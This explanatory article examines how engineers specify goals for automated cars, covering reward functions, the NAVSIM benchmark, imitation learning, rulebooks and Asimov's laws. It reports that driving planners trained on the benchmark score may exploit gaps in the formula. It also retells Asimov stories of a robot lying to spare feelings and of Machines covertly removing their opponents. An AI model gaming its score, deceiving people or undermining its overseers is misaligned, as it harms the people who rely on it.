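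Trading off real outcomes is less dangerous than rewarding habits. A car scored partly on fuel cost may accelerate more gently, but if the weights are right, it will still accelerate hard to escape a crash. A car rewarded for a habit can gain points while its driving as a whole gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

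For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison. One of these was the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave a point for every metre travelled, so a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501, while staying parked scored zero. By their reading, the reward subtracted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, the same amount the car gained by moving 0.02 millimetres.

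The other two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

parked score = p × success score + (1 − p) × crash score

In a paper about turning at junctions, the parked car scored −1, a successful turn 0.8 and a crash −10.1. Driving and parking therefore scored equally at a success rate of p = 0.835, or about five successful turns for every crash. A turn was about 20 metres long, so the break-even point was one crash every 0.11 kilometres. For the other paper, about driving through crowds, it was one crash every 1.02 kilometres. That was the strictest of the nine rewards, yet a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver and still score as well as a parked one.

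Comparing these figures with human averages per kilometre is somewhat unfair, because both papers covered short, difficult manoeuvres, while the human averages include long stretches of easy road. Still, no passenger would accept a driver who crashed on one turn in six. The research was done in simulators, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so the review is not evidence about the software in commercial robotaxis.

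A score for progress alone can also go wrong. The obvious measure is the fraction of the route completed, but it gives a car that always stops halfway the same average score as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The harm of being dropped halfway depends on the errand, and a car seldom has the information to tell whether a passenger is going to the chemist's for a snack or for urgent medicine.

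They suggest that expressing everything in money might be a principled way to set the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the 1.5 seconds lost by slowing from 15 to 10 mph over 20 metres costs 0.8 cents, and slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing somebody by more than about one in 1.4 billion. This is Learned Hand's test of negligence with actual prices. However, it adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can justify putting a pedestrian at risk to save a passenger time.

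### A benchmark that multiplies and adds

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems in *NAVSIM*, the benchmark with the jerk limit. A planner receives camera and lidar data from one moment in a recording of real traffic and outputs a fixed path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Because the others can't react to the car, the test needs little computation but is unsuitable for longer manoeuvres.

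The original version of the score for each scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The terms are as follows.

- NC stands for "no collisions". It is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. A collision counts as the car's fault if it hits something with its front, hits something stationary, or is struck from the side while straddling lanes or off the road, as *FlowR2A* (2026) explains.
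- DAC, "drivable area compliance", is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road surface and 1 otherwise.
- EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a reference planner called PDM-Closed could safely achieve.
- TTC is 0 if the car would ever be less than a second from a collision if it kept its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within their limits and 0 otherwise.

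Multiplication makes the first two terms work almost like constraints. If the car hits a cyclist, its score for the scene is zero, however far and smoothly it drives. Among the other three terms, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, as these invented plans show.

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Full progress, safe and smooth | 1.00 |
| Full progress, but too much jerk | 0.83 |
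| Half the progress, safe and smooth | 0.79 |
| Full progress, but less than a second from a collision | 0.58 |
| Standing still | 0.58 |
| Full progress, but hits a bollard | 0.29 |
| Full progress, but one wheel on the pavement | 0.00 |

Some of these results are debatable, such as the jerky plan beating the careful one. Comfort has a weight of only 2, so a plan that fails on comfort can make up for it with 40 percentage points more progress. Dauner and colleagues defend their weights by noting that the top three entries in a 2024 competition with 143 teams would have kept their places if all the weights had been equal. This suggests that the ranking of those entries was robust, but a planner trained on the score might still drive differently with other weights.

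The benchmark also averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes, so progress can still compensate for collisions. A planner that scores 0.85 in every scene ranks below one that causes a collision in every twentieth scene and scores 0.95 in the rest, because the second planner averages 0.90.

Human drivers don't get full marks. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists their results beside those of PDM-Closed, which has perfect information about the scene.

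| | Human drivers | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 100 | 94.6 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 99.8 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 89.9 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 86.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 99.9 |
| Overall score | 94.8 | 89.1 |

The humans lost about five points, almost all because they didn't go as far as PDM-Closed could have. Some may have been dawdling, but others may have slowed down for a good reason that the score doesn't include. A planner could therefore outscore them just by driving further in each scene, without being any safer or more comfortable. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because Dauner and colleagues excluded scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, partly to remove errors in the data.

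PDM-Closed chooses its movements with the same kind of score. Its results are what one would expect from a planner that weights progress two and a half times as heavily as comfort. However, its progress score is bound to be nearly perfect, because progress is measured against PDM-Closed itself.

### Crawling past the van for full marks

The original formula has no term for driving on the wrong side of the road. The oncoming lane is part of the drivable area, so a car can use it freely as long as it doesn't come too close to anyone. A second version of the benchmark closed this gap. *Vault* (2026) gives the new formula:

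score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC covers driving direction, TLC covers traffic lights, and LK rewards keeping to the middle of the lane. Two terms, HC and EC, replace the old comfort term. HC joins the plan to the car's recorded motion just before it, to detect a jolt at the start of the plan. EC compares plans made at successive moments, because a car whose plans keep changing gives an uncomfortable ride even if each plan is smooth.

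According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the direction term depends on how far the car travels in the oncoming lane within one second. It is 1 for less than 2 metres, ½ for 2 metres to just under 6, and 0 for 6 metres or more. Passing the double-parked van requires 20 metres in that lane.

| Speed past the van | Distance in one second | Direction term | Time in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mph | 1.8 m | 1 | 11 s |
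| 10 mph | 4.5 m | ½ | 4.5 s |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 0 | 3 s |

The car avoids the penalty by crawling, which keeps it in the path of oncoming traffic almost four times as long as a pass at 15 mph would. Going slowly does protect a pedestrian behind the van, but the direction term does not take pedestrians into account.

The new version also cancels most penalties in scenes where the recorded human driver committed the same violation. If that driver crossed the line to get round the van, a planner may cross it at any of the three speeds without losing points for direction. This sensibly allows for exceptions that nobody wrote down, but it makes the score depend on which driver was recorded.

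Flaws like these matter more now that developers train planners on the benchmark's own score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) names two such planners, ReCogDrive and NoRD, and a third, Qwen-Drive, whose reward has slightly different weights and an extra term for staying close to the path the human took. The extra term makes it harder for the planner to raise its reward through odd manoeuvres that no person would attempt. When a planner's score rises after this kind of training, the planner may be driving better or exploiting gaps in the formula more effectively. To find out which, somebody has to test it on a measure it was not trained on, or watch it drive.

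Training on a multiplied score also has a technical drawback. A plan that clips a kerb and one that hits a crowd both score zero, so the program can't learn that the first was nearly right. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this can make learning unstable. It instead treats collisions and the other multiplied terms as soft constraints, with a target of 99% compliance. At that rate, a car judged in four-second stretches of ordinary traffic would commit a violation about every seven minutes. The benchmark's scenes are harder than ordinary traffic, but the target shows that a constraint can become much looser in training than it was in the specification.

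### Copying human drivers

Because a good score is so hard to write down, many engineers have the car learn from people instead. The most direct way is imitation, in which engineers train a program on recordings of human driving to make the same movements in the same situations. Nobody has to define comfort or decide how much delay to accept for a comfortable gap, because the recordings already show how drivers made that trade-off.

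Researchers traditionally measure how well a program imitates human driving by the average distance between its path and the human's. Dauner and colleagues object that this penalizes a safe path on the other side of an obstacle, while a path that clips a parked car can score well if it stays close to the human's. In one popular collection of recordings, about three quarters of the scenes show a car driving straight ahead. A program that ignored the cameras and only extended the car's recent motion matched the best results on that collection.

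A second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the weights that would make the observed driving the best choice. In the earlier example of a car pushed off its path by a gust, an engineer who sees a person make the gentle correction can infer that the driver's steering weight is above 4. Further observations narrow the range. Real drivers are inconsistent, so practical methods assume only that people choose better-scoring movements more often. Similar reasoning can help a car work out what another driver is trying to do.

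Traditional versions of this method learn only the weights, so somebody still has to choose the terms. Newer versions use neural networks to learn the whole function, but Knox and colleagues warn that nobody can fully check the result without already knowing the right answer. They suggest applying their eight checks to learned rewards too, for example by asking whether a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores better than staying parked.

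Both approaches copy people's violations along with their skill. Recordings of driving don't label which actions were lawful, and a program trained to match them learns the habits that most drivers share. If most drivers roll through a stop sign, the program will learn to do the same. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward function in which a full stop is worth less than the roughly three seconds it takes. That may accurately describe these drivers' preferences, but the law still requires them to stop.

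Engineers can remove traffic violations from the recordings, but finding them requires the machine-readable rules that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Removing every violation would also remove sensible ones, such as crossing a solid line to get round a van. The recordings contain few emergencies, so a program has little to copy in the situations where its decisions matter most.

### Riding with a copy of oneself

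People might not like being passengers in a car that perfectly copies their own driving, even if they drive lawfully. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students and a driving simulator. Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a second session, they rode in simulated automated cars with four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by their clumsy braking.

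Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. On average they preferred a more defensive style, with longer gaps and slower turns. But on each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was most like their own, and between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation was 0.86 between the style they preferred and the one they thought was theirs, but only 0.40 between the one they thought was theirs and their actual style.

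People's preferences also changed with the situation. In a task where the car ahead slowed and forced a lane change, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. One of them, riding in a car that copied their own driving, complained that it left more room than they would have.

The study was small, and 12 of the participants were between 18 and 24. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt any braking. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a recording of how people drive shows how they want to be driven. It covers only people inside the car, and a pedestrian or cyclist might choose yet another style.

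### Asking people which drive is better

Ratings avoid both problems, because people can judge driving that they would never do themselves, including crashes. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), most of them at the automated-driving company Motional, created 92 simulated traffic situations with several ways of driving through each. They showed pairs of videos to 65 experienced drivers, who picked the more reasonable drive in each pair. The drivers made 40,560 choices across 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

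| Size of the majority | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60% to 70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70% to 80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80% to 90% | 268 | 16% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 45% |

People largely agreed on nearly half the pairs and were close to evenly divided on about a tenth. The median annotator agreed with the overall verdict 84.1% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how well any formula can be expected to match the verdicts.

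Helou and colleagues then trained several programs to predict the verdicts from 14 measures of how badly each drive broke a rule, such as keeping clear of pedestrians or staying in lane. The most accurate program, a combination of many decision trees called a random forest, was right for 82.3% of the pairs. A simple weighted sum of the measures was right for 79.1%. On the pairs that divided people most evenly, the two were right for only 61% and 54%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

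The random forest and the weighted sum both made a serious error that their average accuracy did not show. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, but both models chose hitting the pedestrian, even though about 14% of the pairs in the data involved collisions. Designers can rule out this particular mistake by giving some rules strict priority instead of weights.

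Ratings can also help to set the numbers within a rule. In one example, 33 of 34 people preferred the much slower of two drives, even though it broke the rule on clearance from pedestrians more seriously. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required clearance should increase more steeply with speed. In another case, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from people beside the road, and none of the 14 annotators preferred this to driving past in lane, evidently because they thought it overcautious.

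The videos were a poor way to judge comfort, because viewers can't feel jerk and find it hard to estimate speed. Some also didn't show clearly whether the car had hit anything.

People's priorities may also differ from place to place. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a fixed order of rules with the same ratings and found that it did not match about 20% of the verdicts. Setting the order separately for each situation gave a better match, but some improvement was expected because a formula with more adjustable parts nearly always fits the data better. An automated car would also need a way to choose the right order for a street that nobody had rated.

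Researchers have started to use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to judge driving in place of a formula. These judges are tested against human preferences between pairs of drives, but *DriveJudge* (2026) found that in many pairs both drives were good and differed only in some detail, such as whether a waiting car stood still or crept forward. Forcing people to pick a winner in these cases adds noise because the choice is arbitrary, so *DriveJudge* removed such pairs from an earlier dataset.

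They also give examples of single drives labelled "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck is reasonable, and driving straight through a red light is not. A third drive is unreasonable because the car stays in the oncoming lane "too long". The label doesn't show whether the three seconds it takes to pass the double-parked van at 15 mph would be too long.

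## Ranking requirements that conflict, and the parallel with Asimov's laws

Safety, law, comfort and progress often require different manoeuvres, as they do beside the double-parked van. If a car chooses by adding up a weighted score for each requirement, a manoeuvre that hits a pedestrian can get the best total. Designers can instead rank the requirements so that a lower one never overrides a higher one. The best-known ranking of this kind is Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction.

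### The Three Laws of Robotics

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, and wanted his robots to be machines that engineers had designed. According to Roger Clarke, who has studied the laws, Asimov formulated them with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in the story "Runaround". In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction.
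2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two laws.

Asimov used these laws to show how a code for robots can fail, and as Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, he never proposed them as a working code. Several of the failures have close counterparts on the road.

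### What goes wrong in the stories

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a man casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. Because the order is casual, the Second Law pulls Speedy forward only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it back harder as the danger grows near the pool. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance, while the men who need the selenium run out of time.

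Under a strict ranking, the order would always outrank self-preservation, and Speedy would walk on to its destruction instead of circling. It circles because the strengths of the laws in its brain vary with the circumstances, so the laws act as weights. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 1 and the danger pushes back with a strength of 16/d², where d is the distance to the pool in metres. The two balance at 4 metres. An order four times as strong would bring the robot only to 2 metres.

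Gerdes and Thornton mention several driving systems that similarly treat hazards as if they repelled the car. Such a car could creep out of a side road until the push from the traffic equalled the pull of its destination, then stay there, partly blocking the road. In the story, one of the men finally breaks a similar balance by walking into danger, which brings in the First Law.

Asimov's story "Liar!", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), is about a robot that can read minds because of a manufacturing accident. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear, and assures one scientist that a colleague loves her. When she learns that he doesn't, she is hurt more than if the robot had told her the truth. She then asks the robot a question that it can't answer or refuse to answer without hurting somebody, and it breaks down.

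On the road, a broad reading of "harm" could stop a car from protecting its own passengers. Goodall observes that the First Law, taken literally, would forbid sudden braking even to avoid a crash, because the occupants could suffer whiplash. The law places preventing harm above obedience and self-preservation, but it does not rank minor injuries below serious ones. If a robotaxi company also counted passengers' disappointment as harm, its software might have to display optimistic arrival times to avoid upsetting them.

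In "Little Lost Robot", from the same collection, researchers at a space station sometimes work in radiation that is harmless for short periods, but ordinary robots keep rushing in to drag them out. The station therefore obtains some robots whose First Law omits the clause against allowing harm "through inaction". The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, because it knows it is quick enough to catch it. Once the weight is falling, gravity rather than the robot would cause the harm, so the shortened law would not require the robot to catch it.

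Both versions of the law would cause trouble in traffic. With the inaction clause, an automated car that detects a pedestrian walking towards somebody else's car might have to move between them. Without it, a car could approach a crossing fast because it is able to brake, and then have no duty to do so. Inaction is also hard to define for a planner that issues commands many times a second, since "carry on as before" is one of the commands.

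In "The Evitable Conflict", Machines manage the world economy and apply the First Law to humanity instead of to individuals. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* explains that the Machines cause small economic disturbances to remove threats such as the members of an organisation that opposes them. Decades later, Asimov made the idea explicit in a "Zeroth Law", which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* says takes precedence over the other three.

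A carmaker that adds up harm across everyone can reason the same way. It could accept Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet, which halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. It could also defend putting unready cars on the road now by arguing that the data they collect will save more people later.

Asimov also wrote about automatic cars. In "Sally" (1953), the law has banned hand-driven cars from the roads, and cars with robot brains have replaced them. A man who tries to steal from a farm for retired cars is found dead with tyre marks on his body, and the Three Laws evidently did not protect him. Real automated cars have to share the road with human drivers, a problem that the ban removes for Asimov's cars.

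### Laws for cars

Gerdes and Thornton adapted Asimov's hierarchy to automated cars:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break the first law.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break the first or second law.
4. It must obey traffic laws, unless obeying them would break one of the first three laws.

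Gerdes and Thornton offer the fourth law only as a possibility. They think automated cars may have to weigh traffic laws against safety and traffic flow, as human drivers do, to fit in.

They replace "harm" with "collision" because a car can predict a collision from positions and speeds. To predict harm, it would also have to know who would be hurt and how badly, and its sensors may not even show which way a cyclist is facing. Predicting injuries could also lead to perverse choices. In Goodall's example, a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, so people who paid for protection become the preferred targets.

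The new wording also removes most of the inaction clause. The car must not start a collision, but it need not sacrifice itself to prevent one it would otherwise not be involved in.

Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that their laws sometimes lead to a worse result overall, for instance when a car causes expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might accept this in return for a clear respect for human life. But the laws can also lead to more deaths, because they ignore how severe a collision is.

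Goodall describes an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will end in a severe crash unless the bus swerves back, which is unlikely. Read literally, the laws for cars favour driving off the bridge, since only that choice is certain to avoid a collision with a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle.

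A planner could instead use Goodall's formula, which multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4, and the bus has a 10% chance of swerving back. Driving off the bridge then scores 10, hitting the bus 4 and squeezing past 9, so the car should hit the bus. Squeezing past would be best only if the chance of the bus swerving back were above 60%. This answer is more sensible, but it depends on the forecasts of injury that Gerdes and Thornton wanted to do without.

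### When no motion satisfies every constraint

A set of constraints is infeasible if no possible motion satisfies them all. An optimisation program normally reports this and stops, but a car travelling at 30 mph keeps moving and still needs a motion to carry out. Soft constraints, which can be broken for a penalty, provide one, and the sizes of the penalties can express a ranking. For example, crossing a line might carry a penalty of 1, hitting a bollard 1,000 and hitting a person a million. Penalties this unequal make the arithmetic unreliable. They also don't fully enforce the ranking, because the penalties for enough small violations can still add up to the penalty for a large one.

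*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) enforces the ranking by searching in rounds. It sorts the rules into ranked classes, and rules in the same class have equal priority. In one example, avoiding collisions is in the top class, lane-keeping and the speed limit are in the middle, and comfort is at the bottom. The planner works through the following steps and stops as soon as it finds a possible motion.

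1. Look for a motion that keeps every rule.
2. Allow violations of the comfort rule, but keep them small.
3. Enforce comfort again, and allow violations in the middle class.
4. Allow violations in both the middle class and the comfort class.
5. Only then allow violations of the collision rule.

The limits of the brakes and steering stay fixed, because relaxing them in the software would not make the car stop any sooner. The number of combinations doubles with each added class. Three classes give eight, and ten give 1,024, which is a lot to search in the second before a crash.

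Xiao and colleagues also use the ranking to judge a drive afterwards. A drive fails if the program can find a better one. The better of two drives is the one whose most serious violation is in the lower class. If both are in the same class, the drive with the smaller maximum violation is better. This comparison ignores how many rules a drive breaks. For example, if violations range from 0 to 1, a car that breaks both the lane rule and the speed limit by 0.35 is judged better than one that breaks only the lane rule, by 0.4.

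The test is also very strict, because a drive fails even when the alternative is only slightly better. Xiao and colleagues expect this could fail too many drives, and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation. An examiner's program can also run for longer than the car had to decide, and it can use a complete record of what everyone did, which the car lacked.

### Rulebooks

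*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the automated-driving company nuTonomy. The method drops the idea of infeasibility, because even when all the possible outcomes are terrible, the car still has to choose the least terrible one.

- A realization is one complete outcome, including the paths of the car and everyone around it.
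- A rule is a function r that gives each realization x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means that x keeps the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations.
- A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, which is a ranking that may have gaps. If one rule ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third. But two rules may have equal rank, or no ranking between them at all.
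- A realization x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more seriously than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less seriously than y does.

How a rule scores violations matters most when the car has to break it. Suppose a rule scores 1 if the car ever exceeds 45 km/h and 0 otherwise. A car that must briefly speed to avoid a crash would then have no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car was speeding, or multiplying that time by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Halving the impact speed cuts this energy to roughly a quarter, so the car would brake even when it could no longer avoid the collision. This measure distinguishes a nudge from a fatal blow, which Gerdes and Thornton's laws don't, and it doesn't require a full forecast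 of injuries.

Their main example has an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. For simplicity, the first three rules score only 0 or 1.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: past the obstacle, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: round it, across the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
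| d: a longer way round, across the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The most important rule is that the path is not blocked, and the least important is that it is short. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance from the obstacle, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. Path a comes last because it is blocked, b comes first because it is the only other path that stays in the lane, and c beats d because it is shorter. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, the order is c, d, b, a.

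When every rule has its own place in the ranking, comparing paths is like putting words in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

If the rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance, paths b, c and d are still better than a, and c is still better than d. But neither b nor c is at least as good as the other, because b goes too close to the obstacle, c leaves the lane, and neither does better than the other on any higher-ranked rule. The two paths are incomparable, which is different from being tied. If b were tied with both c and d, then c and d would be tied with each other, but c is better than d.

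A partial ranking therefore lets a regulator settle only the priorities that matter to the public. Ideally, Censi and colleagues suggest, national regulations would set the priorities between conflicting rules after public discussion, and developers would complete the ranking. Two companies' cars could then follow the same rulebook but pass the same obstacle differently. This freedom is convenient for the companies but makes their cars harder for other drivers to predict.

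Developers can complete a rulebook by ranking two rules that had no ranking between them, merging rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses the original rulebook's preference for one outcome over another. Adding a rule higher up can reverse such a preference, and important additions seldom belong at the bottom. For example, a new duty to stay stopped for school buses has to outrank progress, so engineers would have to recheck decisions they had already approved.

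### Why a strict ranking keeps the car in the car park

Under a strict ranking, a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher one. Most possible paths satisfy a top rule of "hit nobody", so ties are common. But if the top rule is to minimise the chance of a crash, ties are rare, because two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk.

If the trip to the station has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash and staying in the car park has none, the car stays parked, however much the passenger needs to catch the train. Goodall draws the same conclusion from the First Law, and imagines a car that does not shift into gear because entering traffic could injure somebody. Even if the designers ruled out staying parked, the car would take a three-hour detour to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

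Ranking crashes by fault has a similar defect. Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook can give avoiding crashes that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, and say that this captures the idea behind responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Applied strictly, this ranking would have the car accept a fatal crash caused by somebody else to avoid scratching a bumper through its own fault.

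One remedy is to set a threshold below which risk counts as zero. If the threshold is two in a million per trip, driving to the station counts as no riskier than staying parked, so the car chooses to make progress. But the car then has no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the threshold. It would raise the risk from 0.1 to 1.9 in a million to save one second, and give up an hour to lower it from 2.1 to 2. The makers also have to decide what the threshold applies to. If they apply it to each manoeuvre, a trip with 50 manoeuvres could carry up to 50 times the threshold risk.

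Ignoring small differences in risk, instead of small risks, can lead to circular preferences. This can happen if the car treats two plans as equally safe when their risks differ by less than one in a million, and then picks the faster one.

| Plan | Crashes per million trips | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| Medium | 1.6 | 25 minutes |
| Fast | 2.2 | 20 minutes |

The medium plan beats the slow one because their risks differ by only 0.6 and the medium plan is faster. The fast plan beats the medium one for the same reason. But the slow plan beats the fast one because their risks differ by 1.2. No plan is best, and the car's choice depends on the order in which its program compares them. A rulebook avoids such circular rankings because each rule must give every outcome a single number, so a rule can use a fixed threshold but not the difference between two outcomes.

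Weights avoid both the circles and the sudden change at a threshold, because each second saved is worth a fixed amount of extra risk. But they again allow pedestrians' safety to be traded for passengers' time, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

Designers can combine the methods, since a rulebook allows weighted sums within a rank. They could put risk above the threshold in the top rank, and a weighted sum of the remaining risk, travel time and comfort in a lower rank. The car would then leave the car park, and would not use up all the permitted risk to save one second. But the designers would have to justify both the threshold and the weights.

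### A robot with two others to save

Even a good ranking does not settle what to do when the best options are tied. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots. One, called A after Asimov, had to reach a goal without falling into a virtual hole. Other robots, which could not detect the hole, stood in for people.

Every half second, robot A simulated about 30 possible actions and predicted where each one would leave everybody up to ten seconds later. If the "person" would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least dangerous for the person. In an illustration of the rule, falling into the hole scores 10 for danger and a slow collision scores 4, so the robot should bump into somebody to keep them out of the hole.

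When one robot headed for the hole, A intercepted it every time. Winfield and colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs in *On internal models, part 2*.

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A had time to save at least one of the two robots. But in the videos it sometimes set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither in time. It made a new decision every half second, regardless of what it had already started to do. When it succeeded, it was because small random differences in timing and position made it detect one danger before the other.

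Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering convenience. A commenter on Winfield's account quoted a solution from Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot faced with equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. Sticking to the choice is probably more important than picking at random, since A had no trouble setting off.

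In this simple experiment, the robots standing in for people moved in nearly straight lines, and A got their positions from an external tracking system. But an automated car also revises its plan many times a second, and could dither for the same reason. If a box lies in the middle of a wide lane, passing it on the left may be almost as good as passing it on the right, and small sensor errors can change which side seems better. At 20 mph, the car gets 4.5 metres closer to the box every half second.

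Designers can make sensor errors less likely to change the car's plan by adding a small penalty for abandoning it. If the penalty is too small, sensor errors will still change the plan, but if it is too large, the car may keep to the left even after a child has stepped out on that side. In a strict ranking, a penalty ranked last would have almost no effect, because it would matter only when plans tie exactly on every higher requirement, and sensor errors make exact ties rare.

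### Repairing the laws or replacing them

In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) argue that the Three Laws are a poor guide for real robots. The stories assume that a robot can make moral decisions, but no real technology can guarantee the right action at the right time in every situation. The paper's summary calls the laws "robot-centric" because they leave most of the responsibility for safety with the robot.

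Murphy and Woods propose three alternative laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. The third lets a robot protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly.

Their approach suits the case in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The car acted on a human's answer, much as the Second Law requires, and had no indication that this would endanger anyone. The problem was how Waymo had divided the work between the car and its staff.

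*Vindicating the Three Laws* takes the opposite view. *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (2025), a preprint that has not been through peer review, blames the failures on vague wording and tries to repair the laws with definitions. It defines the expected damage to a person h from an action a as

d(a, h) = E [ ∫ e^(−λt) · r(t) dt ], with t running from 0 to T

Here r(t) is the rate at which the action damages the person at time t, T is how far ahead the robot must look, and λ determines how quickly later damage loses weight. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The robot must keep d below a threshold X for each person separately, unless that person has given informed consent. If no action does this, the robot chooses the action that does the least damage to the worst-affected person, and uses total damage only to break ties.

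These definitions solve several of the problems in the stories. If X is high enough, a car may brake despite a small risk of whiplash, and it may leave the driveway. The separate limit for each person also rules out the Machines' reasoning in "The Evitable Conflict", at least when some action keeps everyone below that limit. But the preprint leaves the values of X and T to the legal authorities, who have not yet quantified "unreasonable risk".

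The repaired laws also have the weakness of thresholds, because they ignore differences in safety between requests that all stay below X. When several requests are permissible, the robot ranks them by the authority of the person asking, by efficiency and by which came first. The preprint is inconsistent about the order of the last two. Its text puts efficiency ahead of which request came first, but its formula reverses them.

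Even with perfect definitions, fictional robots and real cars would differ in some ways. Asimov later explained the laws as principles for any tool, which should be safe to use, do its job and stay intact. A tool mainly endangers its user, but a car also endangers people outside it, and the passenger's consent can't excuse the risk to them. The Second Law doesn't suit a robotaxi because it gives a passing stranger as much right to command the car as the passenger or a police officer.

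Perhaps a car should not always obey even its own passengers. Gerdes and Thornton observe that the test cars they know of have an emergency switch that returns control to the driver at any time. This ranks a human command above the car's own efforts to avoid a crash, whereas Asimov's laws rank preventing harm above obedience. They ask whether a car that predicts a collision should hand control to someone who has been reading and has a second to work out what is happening.

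The First Law also concerns harm that a robot causes or could prevent, while most decisions in traffic involve small probabilities of harm that depend on what other people do. Researchers at Britain's National Robotarium, writing in The Conversation, still hope to guarantee that automated cars' decisions always comply with the First Law. They accept that the rules of the road sometimes conflict and that a car must then ignore at least one.

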